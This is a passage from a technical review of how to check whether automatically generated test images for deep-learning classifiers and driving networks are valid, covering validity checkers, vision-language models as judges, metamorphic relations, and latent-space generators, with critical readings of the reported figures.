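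A checker can be useful even when it is only slightly more accurate than accepting every picture. On SVHN, 19.1% of the pictures were invalid, and DeepNaqqal was wrong on 14.1% of all pictures. If every error was an invalid picture that it accepted, it still caught at least a quarter of the invalid ones. The same reasoning gives at least half on MNIST. Pretraining seems to matter, since a smaller network without it scored only 76.9% on SVHN, worse than accepting everything.

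### How well does it handle a new generator?

DAIV, an older kind of checker, scored 93.9% on ImageNet, while DeepNaqqal, which was trained on human judgments, scored 92.9%. DAIV probably got its small lead by accepting every picture. Maryam and colleagues explain a gap in another experiment by saying that some generators had produced only valid pictures, and the ImageNet generators missing from that experiment are DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations. DAIV scored 100% on both, so it accepted all of their pictures. On Sinvad's pictures, DAIV, LLaVA and DeepNaqqal all scored exactly 77.3%, which would be a strange coincidence unless all three accepted every picture. DAIV also accepted every ImageNet picture in the 2023 audit. If it did so again, 93.9% is the score for accepting everything, and DeepNaqqal scored a point lower mainly because it rejected about 5% of DLFuzz's valid pictures.

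On new generators, DeepNaqqal does about as well as accepting every input on all three datasets. On SVHN, it did better than accepting everything on house numbers from DeepJanus (73.7% versus 60.5%) and DeepXplore (86.8% versus 76.5%), but its average lost most of this gain because it rejected valid pictures from DLFuzz and Sinvad.

The MNIST figure is very weak evidence of how well the checker would work on new generators. People found only 19 of the MNIST pictures invalid, 18 from DeepXplore and one from Feature Perturbations, so the test set contained no invalid digits from the other three generators. When Maryam and colleagues left out DeepXplore, the training data contained only one invalid digit and altered copies of it. A score of 84.3% is respectable under those conditions, since accepting everything gets 80.6%, but it isn't evidence that the checker had learned what makes a digit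 unreadable.

DeepNaqqal agrees with people much more often on generators it was trained on. When trained and tested only on DeepJanus's house numbers, which DAIV had rejected wholesale, it agreed with people 94.4% of the time. On Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, it reached 86.3% after training on similar pictures. It therefore seems able to learn that a patchwork of familiar textures is meaningless, but only from examples. A tester who adopts it will probably need to label some pictures from their own generator.

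It is unclear how many labels that takes. Maryam and colleagues report that with a tenth of the training pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.3 on SVHN. But a tenth of the MNIST training set is about 33 pictures, of which one or two would be invalid. The resulting accuracy was less than a point above that of accepting every picture as valid, so this is weak evidence that a few labels are enough.

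The human labels cover only tests made from 5s and pizzas, so nobody has measured whether the checker can recognise invalid tests made from other classes, such as 8s or dogs. The labels also leave out the pictures on which the two crowdworkers disagreed. On SVHN these were more than a quarter of the total, and they were presumably the hardest to judge. In ordinary use a checker would have to judge them too, so its agreement with any one person would probably be lower than 85.9%.

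### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model needs no training data from the task, only a description of what counts as valid. Maryam and colleagues gave LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 a definition for each dataset and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the models perform worse, because they repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the picture showed.

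The models' errors on digits were large and inconsistent. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's MNIST digits and GPT-4o 46%, although people could read all of them. LLaVA accepted 96% of the same digits but agreed with people on only 32% of the digits from Feature Perturbations, nearly all of which were valid. Maryam and colleagues suspect that such small, constrained pictures are rare in the models' training data. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because crowdworkers chose which digit a picture showed, while the models had to decide whether it was a plausible example of a handwritten digit. A noisy 5 is easy to name but not very plausible as a scan of handwriting, so GPT-5.1 may have applied a stricter standard than the crowdworkers did. OpenAI's newer models might do better.

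Other recent work asks these models different questions. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) asks InternVL3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-it whether a vehicle's camera could plausibly have recorded a driving scene. The prompt tells the models to ignore compression artefacts and sensor noise, so the check tests realism but exempts the kind of pixel noise that DAIV penalised. *SafeFix* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B to check the label directly. It asks whether the object in a generated picture has the intended attributes and still belongs to its original class, and keeps the picture only if every answer is yes.

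More recent models can be good at finding visual flaws. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), models and people assessed AI-generated images. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 84.4% overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.3%, both above the best human result of 72.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 70.0%. Finding flaws concerns realism rather than validity, but the spread between the models suggests that testers should check the particular model they intend to use.

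*VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates pictures for training vision-language models, compares its automatic filter with human judgments. People audited 140 generated pictures and found 109 correct and 31 wrong. The filter passed one of the wrong pictures (3.2%) and rejected ten of the correct ones (9.2%). Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 78% for accepting everything, but the two error rates are more informative because they don't depend on the proportion of pictures that were correct. With only 31 wrong pictures, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 17%.

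*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) includes the largest test of a vision-language model as a checker. It generates failures for models that answer questions about pictures by altering the picture, the question or both. For each reported failure, Llama-4-Maverick receives the original picture, question and answer, and judges whether the altered input is valid and still has the same answer. It does this before receiving the tested model's output, so the output can't influence its decision. It then judges whether the output is wrong in a separate call.

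The judging model confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 reported failures. Graduate students labelled a sample without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 89% to 94% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections. These figures imply that the model rejected roughly 60% to 80% of the false failures and only 1% to 4% of the true ones. The estimate is rough, because the students checked rejections only for tests that altered both picture and question. Even so, the model did far better than DAIV or SelfOracle did on digits.

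Duan and colleagues also report that the model agreed with people on 95.6% of 90 pictures that a generative model had only encoded and rebuilt. Accepting every picture would have scored about as well, since, according to the model's outputs, rebuilding changed the answer for only 2% to 6% of such pictures.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement over the digit experiments comes from the model. The pictures were ordinary photographs, which suit vision-language models better than 28-by-28 digits, and earlier filters had already removed many bad tests. The judging model could also compare each test with its original, as can the checker in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025). This mainly helps detect changed answers, which were the more common fault. The judging model rejected 14.8% of the reported failures because the right answer had changed, and 2.1% because the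 input was invalid or the model could not decide.

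## Which changes to an input leave the right answer unchanged?

On SVHN and in the large test of vision-language models, reported failures more often turned out to be false because the right answer had changed than because people couldn't read the picture. A tester could avoid most of these false reports by making only changes that leave the right answer as it was. Software engineers call this kind of knowledge a metamorphic relation: a known change to a program's input implies a known relation between its outputs. As a formula,

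$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)),$$

where $p$ is a correct program, $f_I$ changes the input, and $f_O$ makes the matching change to the output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, take the sine function as their example. (They are a different team from the Zhang, Keung and colleagues who compared validity checkers with people.) Since $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$, a tester can run a program on 1.3 and on −1.3 and report a fault if the outputs aren't opposite, without knowing the sine of 1.3. Passing such a test proves little, because a program that always returns 0 passes too.

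For a classifier, the output should normally stay the same, so the relation is $N(\tau(x)) = N(x)$, where $N$ is the network and $\tau$ is a change such as blur. Arif and colleagues instead compare the output with the known label, and define a network's robustness to a change as the fraction of test pictures on which it still gives that label. Both versions assume that the change leaves the right answer $S(x)$ the same, so that $S(\tau(x)) = S(x)$, which is also the assumption behind copying a seed's label. The relation for sines follows from trigonometry, but this assumption can't be proved for blurred pictures, and it holds only for some pictures and some amounts of blur.

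### A tolerance for steering angles

A driving network outputs a number, and a car can safely follow slightly different lines through the same bend. If the relation required identical angles, nearly every test would count as a failure. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, therefore allow a deviation that depends on how accurate the network was to begin with:

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

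Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the recorded steering angle for picture $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the angle the network outputs for the changed picture, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

DeepTest tested three networks that had ranked second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity. The car's steering angle is at most 25 degrees either way, and the networks output it divided by 25. One network, Chauffeur, had an error of 0.06. If that figure is on the same scale, $\lambda = 5$ allows a squared deviation of $5 \times 0.06 = 0.30$, which is a deviation of 0.55, or 13.7 degrees. If the recorded angle is 4 degrees to the left and Chauffeur steers 8 degrees to the right on a rainy copy of the picture, the deviation is 12 degrees, or 0.48, and its square is 0.23. DeepTest reports a failure with $\lambda = 3$,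 where the limit is 0.18, but passes the same output with $\lambda = 5$, although the car is turning the wrong way.

A strict tolerance causes the opposite error. With $\lambda = 1$, Chauffeur may deviate by only 6.1 degrees, so a slightly wider but safe path through a bend can count as a failure. The table gives the number of failures reported across all three networks. "Simple changes" are blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting.

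| $\lambda$ | Deviation allowed for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

At $\lambda = 5$ the tool reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from a search that combined changes. Tian and colleagues inspected them and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms, though they describe this inspection as subjective and approximate. The false-alarm rate was 8% for simple changes and under 1% for fog. They did not count missed failures, so nobody knows how many of the 5,392 rain failures reported at $\lambda = 1$ but not at $\lambda = 5$ were real mistakes.

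Because the tolerance depends on the network's own error, the least accurate network is also allowed the largest deviations. At $\lambda = 5$, the network with an error of 0.05 may deviate by 12.5 degrees and the one with an error of 0.10 by 17.7 degrees. The failure counts therefore don't fairly compare the safety of the three networks.

### Why fixed limits fail

The simplest way to keep the right answer unchanged is to limit the size of each change. DeepTest's ranges included rotations of 3 to 30 degrees, shifts of 10 to 100 pixels, and brightness increases of 10 to 100 grey levels. But no single limit works for every picture, because the effect of a change depends on what the picture shows.

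How far a digit can safely be rotated depends on the digit, since an upside-down 6 is a 9 but an upside-down 0 is still a 0. For untidy handwriting, it also depends on the particular example. The safe change in brightness depends on how bright the image already is. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that brightening a dark picture can make objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Suppose a road has grey level 60 and its lane marking 140. Adding 100 gives 160 and 240, and the marking is as distinct as before. If they start at 170 and 230, adding 100 takes both past the maximum of 255, so both become pure white and the marking disappears.

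Fog can also hide the road completely, and then no steering angle is right. Even in moderate fog, the relation covers only part of good driving, because a careful driver would steer the same way but slow down. DeepTest couldn't check speed, since the three networks it tested output only a steering angle.

Moving a road picture sideways also changes the right answer. If the picture moves 50 pixels to the right, the car appears further left in its lane, and a competent driver would steer back towards the middle. Tian and colleagues illustrate a false alarm caused by a shift of 50 pixels in each direction. They also acknowledge that the right steering angle after a 30-degree rotation is hard to define without knowing what is in the picture.

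To reduce such false alarms, they added a filter for simple changes. It keeps a type and size of change only if

$$\left|\text{MSE}_{\text{changed}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}\right| \le \epsilon,$$

meaning that the network's average error on the changed pictures stays close to its error on the originals. This does remove large rotations, but it uses the network under test to decide which tests are fair. If a network steers badly on nearly every picture rotated by 6 degrees, its average error at 6 degrees rises and the filter discards all of those tests. A consistent weakness is therefore less likely to appear in the results than an occasional one. The filter doesn't apply to rain and fog, where Tian and colleagues simply assume that the right angle stays the same.

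### Weather made by a GAN

DeepTest simulated fog and rain with photo-editing filters. Zhang and colleagues object that its fog looks like smoke laid over a dimmed picture, and its rain looks like lines drawn on top. Real fog gets thicker with distance, and real rain wets the windscreen and blurs the view.

Their own tool, DeepRoad, adds snow and rain to driving scenes with UNIT, which combines GANs and VAEs. They trained UNIT on sunny frames from Udacity's recordings and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. UNIT doesn't need pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather. One encoder turns a sunny frame into latent coordinates that describe the scene, and a separate generator builds a snowy picture from them. Training also penalises differences between an original frame and the result of converting it to snow and back, which discourages the model from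 altering the road.

DeepRoad reports a failure if a network's steering angles for a sunny frame and its converted version differ by more than a fixed bound. In snow, raising the bound from 10 to 40 degrees reduced failures from 4,839 to 653 for the network Chauffeur and from 334 to 14 for Rwightman. In rain, a network called Autumn had 5,279 failures at every bound from 10 to 40 degrees.

Autumn's constant count suggests a cause other than ordinary misjudgement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use earlier frames as Chauffeur does. But Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between frames, and DeepRoad converts each frame separately. Raindrops and textures could jump between converted frames and create movement that no camera would record. The sequence would then be an invalid test, even though each frame might look fine.

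Nobody measured how often converting a picture left the right answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues printed examples for readers to judge, and they acknowledge that the GAN may leave out trees or cars. If it removes a car that the driver was steering around, the correct steering angle changes.

The final version of DeepRoad also includes a validity checker, which is meant to run in the car and hand control to the driver when an input is unlike the training data. The checker uses VGGNet, an existing image classifier, to extract features of content and texture, and compresses them to three dimensions. It then computes the average distance from the new picture to its 100 nearest neighbours among 600 training pictures. On real photographs, a threshold of 2.5 for this average rejected all of the rainy pictures, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Rejecting that many sunny pictures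 would make the checker of little use on the road, though a different threshold might do better.

A likelihood check can't show whether a snowy picture still has the same road as its sunny original. If a self-driving car hands over control in heavy snow, it is more useful to test whether the handover works in those conditions.

### Limits measured on people

Hu and colleagues replace fixed limits with measurements of what people can still recognise. They first need a scale that allows for differences between pictures, so they define visual change as

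$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture,} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original picture's visual information remains in the changed one. An increase in brightness can count as no change to a dark picture, while the same increase counts as a large change to a bright one.

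About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and chose between "car" and "not car". The ImageNet experiment used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and compression, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

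To find the limit for a change such as frost, the program sorts the pairs by $\Delta_v$, groups them into intervals, and smooths the results. It then uses a statistical test to find the smallest $\Delta_v$ at which people's accuracy is significantly lower than on the originals. A second limit marks the point where people's answers start to differ from those they gave for the originals. This second limit is closer to label preservation.

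For frost on ImageNet pictures, people's accuracy held until the visual change reached 0.84, and their answers stayed the same until 0.91. Accuracy held until 0.98 for defocus blur but only until 0.48 for colour changes. For contrast, accuracy held until 0.77, but individual answers began to change at 0.28. On CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures, both limits for frost were 0.61. A tester therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of change and each kind of picture. Within one dataset the limits appear stable, since random subsets with 60% of the pictures gave similar curves.

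ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of altered ImageNet pictures, covers a narrower range of noise, blur and frost than people can handle, but a wider range of brightness. Hu and colleagues then tested 13 networks on changes within the human limits. They required each network to be as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals, and to answer as consistently as it did under minimal change. No network met these requirements with 95% confidence.

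That result partly overstates the networks' weaknesses. Added noise lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy only from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the confidence rule is so strict that even a network with no measured drop would fail it. But some weaknesses were substantial. Changes in contrast lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 99.36% to 91.33%.

The limits are better suited to requirements for a whole system than to checking single tests, because they describe average human accuracy, and a particular picture can be unreadable even though its visual change is within the limit. A smaller study would also tend to produce looser limits. If people correctly classify 95% of originals, a drop to 90% is significant with 500 answers but not with 20. The short viewing time probably makes the limits tighter, since people with longer to look would recognise more. The limits also depend on the task,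 since somebody may be able to see that a picture contains a car long after the make has become impossible to identify.

### Comparing each picture with its original

An alternative is to judge each changed picture separately. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Delaram Ghobari and colleagues describe HiL-TV, a checker that compares the picture with its original and asks a person when it is unsure. It works as follows:

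1. People label some pairs of pictures as valid or invalid, for example a tenth of the collection.
2. The program calculates 13 similarity scores for each pair, including VIF, differences in pixel values and differences in learned features. It trains a small classifier on the scores.
3. It accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a chosen level.
4. People label a random batch of the remaining pairs, the program retrains its classifier, and it returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

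The main experiment used data from SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in power-grid equipment. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how its network would perform in Canada. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three intensities each, which gave 7,623 new pictures.

Two trained labellers rejected pictures with missing equipment, invented objects, severe blur or unnatural lighting. The researchers discarded pictures on which the two disagreed, leaving 6,493. Experts at the company then checked whether each picture that had passed still showed the same defects, because the labellers couldn't reliably tell whether a defect such as a cracked insulator was still there after snow was added. After both checks, only 54.2% of the pictures were valid. The usual assumption that weather leaves the right answer unchanged may therefore fail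 for snow drawn by a program, even if it holds for real snow.

HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pictures and 99% when they labelled 43%, counting the human labels as correct. On the pictures it decided by itself, its accuracy was about 95% and 98% respectively. If people had labelled a random 19.5% and accepted the rest, overall accuracy would have been only 63%, so the improvement is large, unlike that of most of the checkers tested on digits.

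The results were weaker on 1,574 CIFAR-10 pairs from the car experiment by Hu and colleagues, where 80.7% of the pairs were valid. When people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, accuracy was at most 90.8%, compared with about 84% from accepting all the remaining pairs as valid. To reach 99%, people had to label 82.1% of the pairs, leaving only 17.9% to the program.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic. The experiments simulated the human helper by looking up the final labels, so the helper never made a mistake. They also left out the industrial pictures on which two people had disagreed. Ghobari and colleagues chose the best settings from 720 runs per dataset after seeing the results, whereas a company starting on new pictures would have to choose them in advance.

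The individual scores help explain why comparison with the original matters. On the industrial pictures, the similarity of learned features correlated with validity at 0.78, and VIF at 0.70. The reconstruction error of a VAE, which is computed from the changed picture alone, correlated at 0.02. Ghobari and colleagues attribute this to a VAE design that they had not adapted to these pictures. That is plausible, but even a well-designed VAE cannot detect that a cracked insulator has become an intact one.

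On the CIFAR-10 pairs, VIF's correlation with validity was only 0.15. This casts doubt on limits based on VIF, because the pictures and labels came from the experiment that produced such limits. The correlation may be low partly because it pools four kinds of change, which have different limits. Still, it suggests that VIF alone is a poor guide to whether people will give a small picture the same label.

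### When several changes occur together

A relation that holds for fog, blur and poor light separately can fail when they are combined. If each change leaves 95% of pictures readable and the effects are independent, about 86% will be readable after all three. The figure could be much lower if the changes hide the same details. The car experiment tested its changes one at a time, so it did not measure human limits for combinations.

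TestifAI estimates the quality of combined changes without producing every combination. Four changes with six levels of severity each, including zero, give 1,296 combinations, but only 171 of these involve two changes or fewer. Arif and colleagues measure quality for those 171 and train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate it for the rest. For images, they use the Kernel Inception Distance, where higher values mean worse quality. The user can then exclude combinations that score above a threshold.

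This score is more informative than the sum of severity levels. In one example, two altered versions of the same photograph each had a total severity of 10, but the one scoring 0.043 looked valid and the one scoring 0.088 did not. By inspection, scores up to about 0.06 seemed acceptable for that dataset, and some combinations of alterations with a total severity of 14 scored below that.

The predictions were almost exact for three of the five tasks, but the average error for the other two was about 0.1. That is more than twice the difference between the valid and invalid versions in the example, so a threshold could be unreliable for those two tasks unless their scores cover a much wider range.

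Arif and colleagues state that TestifAI doesn't assess whether combined changes preserve meaning. Its score describes a whole group of pictures and doesn't compare each one with its original. If a change turned every 6 into a clear 9 and every 9 into a clear 6, the group would look almost the same and the score would stay low, even though the labels on those pictures would all be wrong.

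## Does searching a generative model's latent space give valid tests?

A tester who relies on fog, blur or rotation can only make changes that somebody has programmed. A generative model learns from data how pictures vary, so a test generator can change a picture by moving through the model's latent space and decoding each new position. If the model is good, positions near those of real pictures decode to plausible pictures, and the search can move much further from its seed than a pixel-level tool could before the picture stopped being plausible. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes this as a search over the manifold, the small region of pixel space where the meaningful pictures lie.

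*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compares pixel space with a generative model's latent space in two demonstrations. In the first, averaging the pixels of two digits lays one faintly over the other, while averaging their latent coordinates and decoding the result gives an image much closer to a single digit. In the second, searches of both spaces started from random points and looked for an image with the same level of surprise (how unusual the network's activations are). Both searches reached that level, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced an image that looks like a digit.

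### One search, step by step

In their benchmark of generative models, Maryam and colleagues use the same search for every model. It minimises fitness, the expected class's lead over its closest rival, which is negative when the network misclassifies the picture. The search runs as follows:

1. The program decodes the seed's latent vector into a picture, and stops if the network already misclassifies it.
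2. It makes 25 slightly different copies of the vector by adding random noise.
3. It decodes the copies, calculates their fitness and keeps the ten with the lowest values.
4. If the lowest value is negative, it reports that picture as a failure and stops. If the lowest value has not changed since the last round, it doubles the size of the noise. Otherwise it returns the noise to its starting size.
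5. It refills the population. For each new vector, it picks two survivors, joins the first part of one to the last part of the other, and adds noise. Then it returns to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

The noise and the limits on it are

$$z' = \text{clamp}\big(z + \delta\,\epsilon,\; z_{\min},\; z_{\max}\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $z$ is the latent vector, $\delta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for every coordinate. Clamping replaces any value outside the range seen in training with the nearest value inside it.

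Suppose the coordinates range from −4 to 4. Maryam and colleagues' larger starting step is a thousandth of the range, or 0.008, and their smaller one is a tenth of that. The best picture so far scores 0.55 for "9" and 0.40 for "4", so its fitness is 0.15. After six rounds without improvement, the step has grown to 0.512. A coordinate of 1.20 that draws noise of −0.9 moves to 0.74. A coordinate of 3.70 that draws 1.1 would move to 4.26, so the program sets it to 4. If the decoded picture scores 0.46 for "9" and 0.49 for "4", its fitness is −0.03 and the program reports a failure.

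Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that validity depends on clamping. Clamping is still a loose limit, because it restricts each coordinate separately. A vector of 100 standard normal coordinates nearly always has a length of about 10, but the limits in this example allow lengths up to 40. The search also doesn't check what the picture shows.

### The closest picture with a different label

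Sinvad, the generator that Kang and colleagues built, uses a VAE. Its main search doesn't stop at the first misclassification but looks for the one closest to the seed, by minimising

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(x) = N(x_0), \\ \lVert E(x) - E(x_0) \rVert & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x_0$ is the seed, $N$ gives the network's label and $E$ is the VAE's encoder. The result tends to lie just across the network's decision boundary, the border between inputs that it labels differently.

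Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, tested whether these pictures look real by checking whether they confuse people. They took 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from a collection of handwritten letters. They altered each seed once with Sinvad and twice with pixel-level methods, producing three pictures on the network's boundary between the same two classes. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each picture resembled each class, from 1 to 5. Out of each seed and its three altered versions, Sinvad's picture was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. The pictures weren't meaningless, since the two ratings for a Sinvad digit added up to 6.12 on average, compared with 6.24 for a real one.

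Kang and colleagues argue that a search through pixels can exploit quirks of the network that people never notice. A search confined to realistic pictures can confuse a good network only by finding a picture that really is confusing. The experiment supports this argument, but it also means that Sinvad's successes are poor evidence of network errors, since neither answer is wrong on a truly ambiguous digit. This fits Riccio and Tonella's audit, in which many of Sinvad's valid digits had lost their seed's label.

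Sinvad seems more useful for finding pairs of classes that a network confuses, which doesn't require a correct label for any single picture. Kang and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had swapped some labels between two classes, then measured how often Sinvad could get the network to change its classification from one class to the other. On MNIST, with at most 10% of the labels wrong, this success rate had a correlation of 0.877 with the amount of swapping, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error.

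A VAE can also change the label before the search begins, because the seed must pass through the encoder and decoder. VAEs with very few latent coordinates rebuilt one untidy 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9. On small ImageNet images, a classifier's accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on a large VAE's reconstructions and 32.6% on a simple VAE's. Maryam and colleagues remove some of these faulty reconstructions by dropping seeds that the network misclassifies after rebuilding.

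### Asking the model for a particular class

A conditional generative model takes a class label as an extra input, so the tester can request an image of a 4 and use "4" as the expected answer. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model to generate tests without a seed image. The method picks a label, samples latent coordinates, and decodes them with a conditional VAE. A second VAE, trained on the latent coordinates of the first, makes the sampled coordinates match those of real images more closely.

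The program can also search for coordinates that make the network uncertain, which it measures by switching off random neurons and seeing how much the output varies. Uncertainty alone could lead to strange pictures, so Byun and colleagues add a plausibility term,

$$\text{plausibility}(u) = \sum_i e^{-u_i^2},$$

where $u_i$ are the latent coordinates. With two coordinates, the position (1, 1) scores 0.74 and (3, 3) scores 0.0002. They report that the method produced thousands of realistic failures, even for well-trained networks. The term has an odd side effect when there are many coordinates. It is largest at the centre of the latent space, where hardly any real pictures lie, so a heavy weight on it would favour bland, average examples.

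Kang and colleagues remark that conditional models make it hard to generate pictures between two classes. This is a drawback for their purpose, but it helps anyone who needs the expected label to be right. The label is still wrong if the generator fails to produce the requested class. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, showed five people pictures from BigGAN, a large conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. In a typical experiment, the majority rejected 53 of 192 pictures (28%) as not showing the requested class, even though the search had not yet changed any of them.

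### Changing features inside the generator

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, also use BigGAN, but they change the values passed between its layers as well as its input. If layer $i$ normally computes $g_i(a)$ from the previous layer's output $a$, the altered layer computes

$$g'_i(a) = g_i(a) + p_i.$$

The additions $p_i$ start at zero. The program follows the gradient to find additions that make the network give a chosen wrong label, while limiting their total size. Early layers affect large features such as an object's shape and position, and late layers affect edges and textures, so the tester can choose the scale of the change. The 2021 experiments used the first six of 18 layers.

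To see whether such tests expose real weaknesses, Dunn and colleagues trained networks to have known faults. One network learned to call a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. When the program changed pictures of palaces until the network called them castles, the sky became visibly cloudier in 67% of them. A pixel-level tool could not have shown this, because the changes it can make are too small to add clouds. Other faults were harder to see. For a network that told mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, only about 15% of the tests revealed the fault.

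Another network called a fruit an orange if leaves surrounded it and a lemon otherwise. The fault was visible in 69% of the tests started from oranges but only 11% of those started from lemons. Dunn and colleagues think BigGAN is unlikely to generate lemons surrounded by leaves. A latent search can't find failures on images its generator can't produce, and these may include the unusual cases a tester most wants to try.

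They also ran the tests on two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. These networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of pixel-level tests made for a different network, close to their 58% and 55% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 27% and 24% of the feature tests. Changed labels explain only part of the drop, since people judged that about 80% of the altered pictures kept their seed's label. Training against small pixel changes evidently gives little protection against changes in larger features. In the 2020 experiments, it even made networks easier to fool when the program altered only the early layers.

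The 80% probably excludes pictures that BigGAN generated wrongly, because in the 2020 procedure people judged an altered picture only if they had accepted the original. Without that filter, the share of tests with the right label would be closer to 0.72 × 0.80, or 58%.

### Aiming for the boundary between two classes

Mimicry (Weissl et al., 2025) searches for pictures to which the network gives nearly equal scores for two classes. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that turns its random coordinates into a second set in which visual features are less mixed together. Chen, Weissl and Stocco explain in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) that Mimicry blends these second coordinates for a picture of one class with those for a picture of another, and searches for the proportions that bring the result close to the boundary between the two classes. They report that Mimicry had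 outperformed Sinvad and DeepJanus in boundary testing.

This shows directly where a network separates cats from dogs. But the blend has features of both animals, so it may be as hard for people to classify as it is for the network.

### How many failures are left after people check them?

Maryam and colleagues compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion) under the same search. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each generator got 100 seeds per task. Two of the 364 human judges looked at each picture and either named the class they saw or said that it showed nothing from the task. The table gives the results for the larger starting step.

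| Task | Generator | Reported failures | Valid | True failures | True failures, share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
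| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Of the 1,104 failures reported in total, 687 were valid pictures and 363, about one in three, were true failures. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most reported failures but the fewest true ones.

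The true validity rates are probably somewhat higher, because Maryam and colleagues counted a picture as valid only if both judges accepted it, and divided by all reported failures, including those on which the judges disagreed. The 73 SVHN diffusion pictures not counted as valid therefore include both unreadable and disputed ones. Riccio and Tonella left disputed pictures out of the total, so the two studies' validity percentages are not comparable.

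Generated images could also pass as valid more easily on ImageNet, because a picture still counted as valid if judges answered "another real-world object". This may be why judges rated 82 of the 87 teddy bear images from the diffusion model as valid but recognized only 46 as teddy bears.

The diffusion model's results depend partly on how Maryam and colleagues set it up. They fine-tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizza, which should make it less likely to drift to another class than BigGAN, their GAN for ImageNet, which had learned all 1,000 classes. They also used a lower guidance setting during the search (1.4) than when generating seeds (3.5). They say this helps to preserve the label, but they also say that a lower setting loosens the link to the text prompt, so it may have caused some of the lost labels.

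Their text overstates some of the differences. They report that the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving tests as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of 7.4. The 32 may be the difference between the two counts. They also report a GAN advantage of up to 7 times on the digit datasets, where the largest ratio in the counts is 3.75.

The VAE's good percentages on ImageNet come from very few tests. The network recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bear images that the VAE reconstructed, so the search could start from only those 14.

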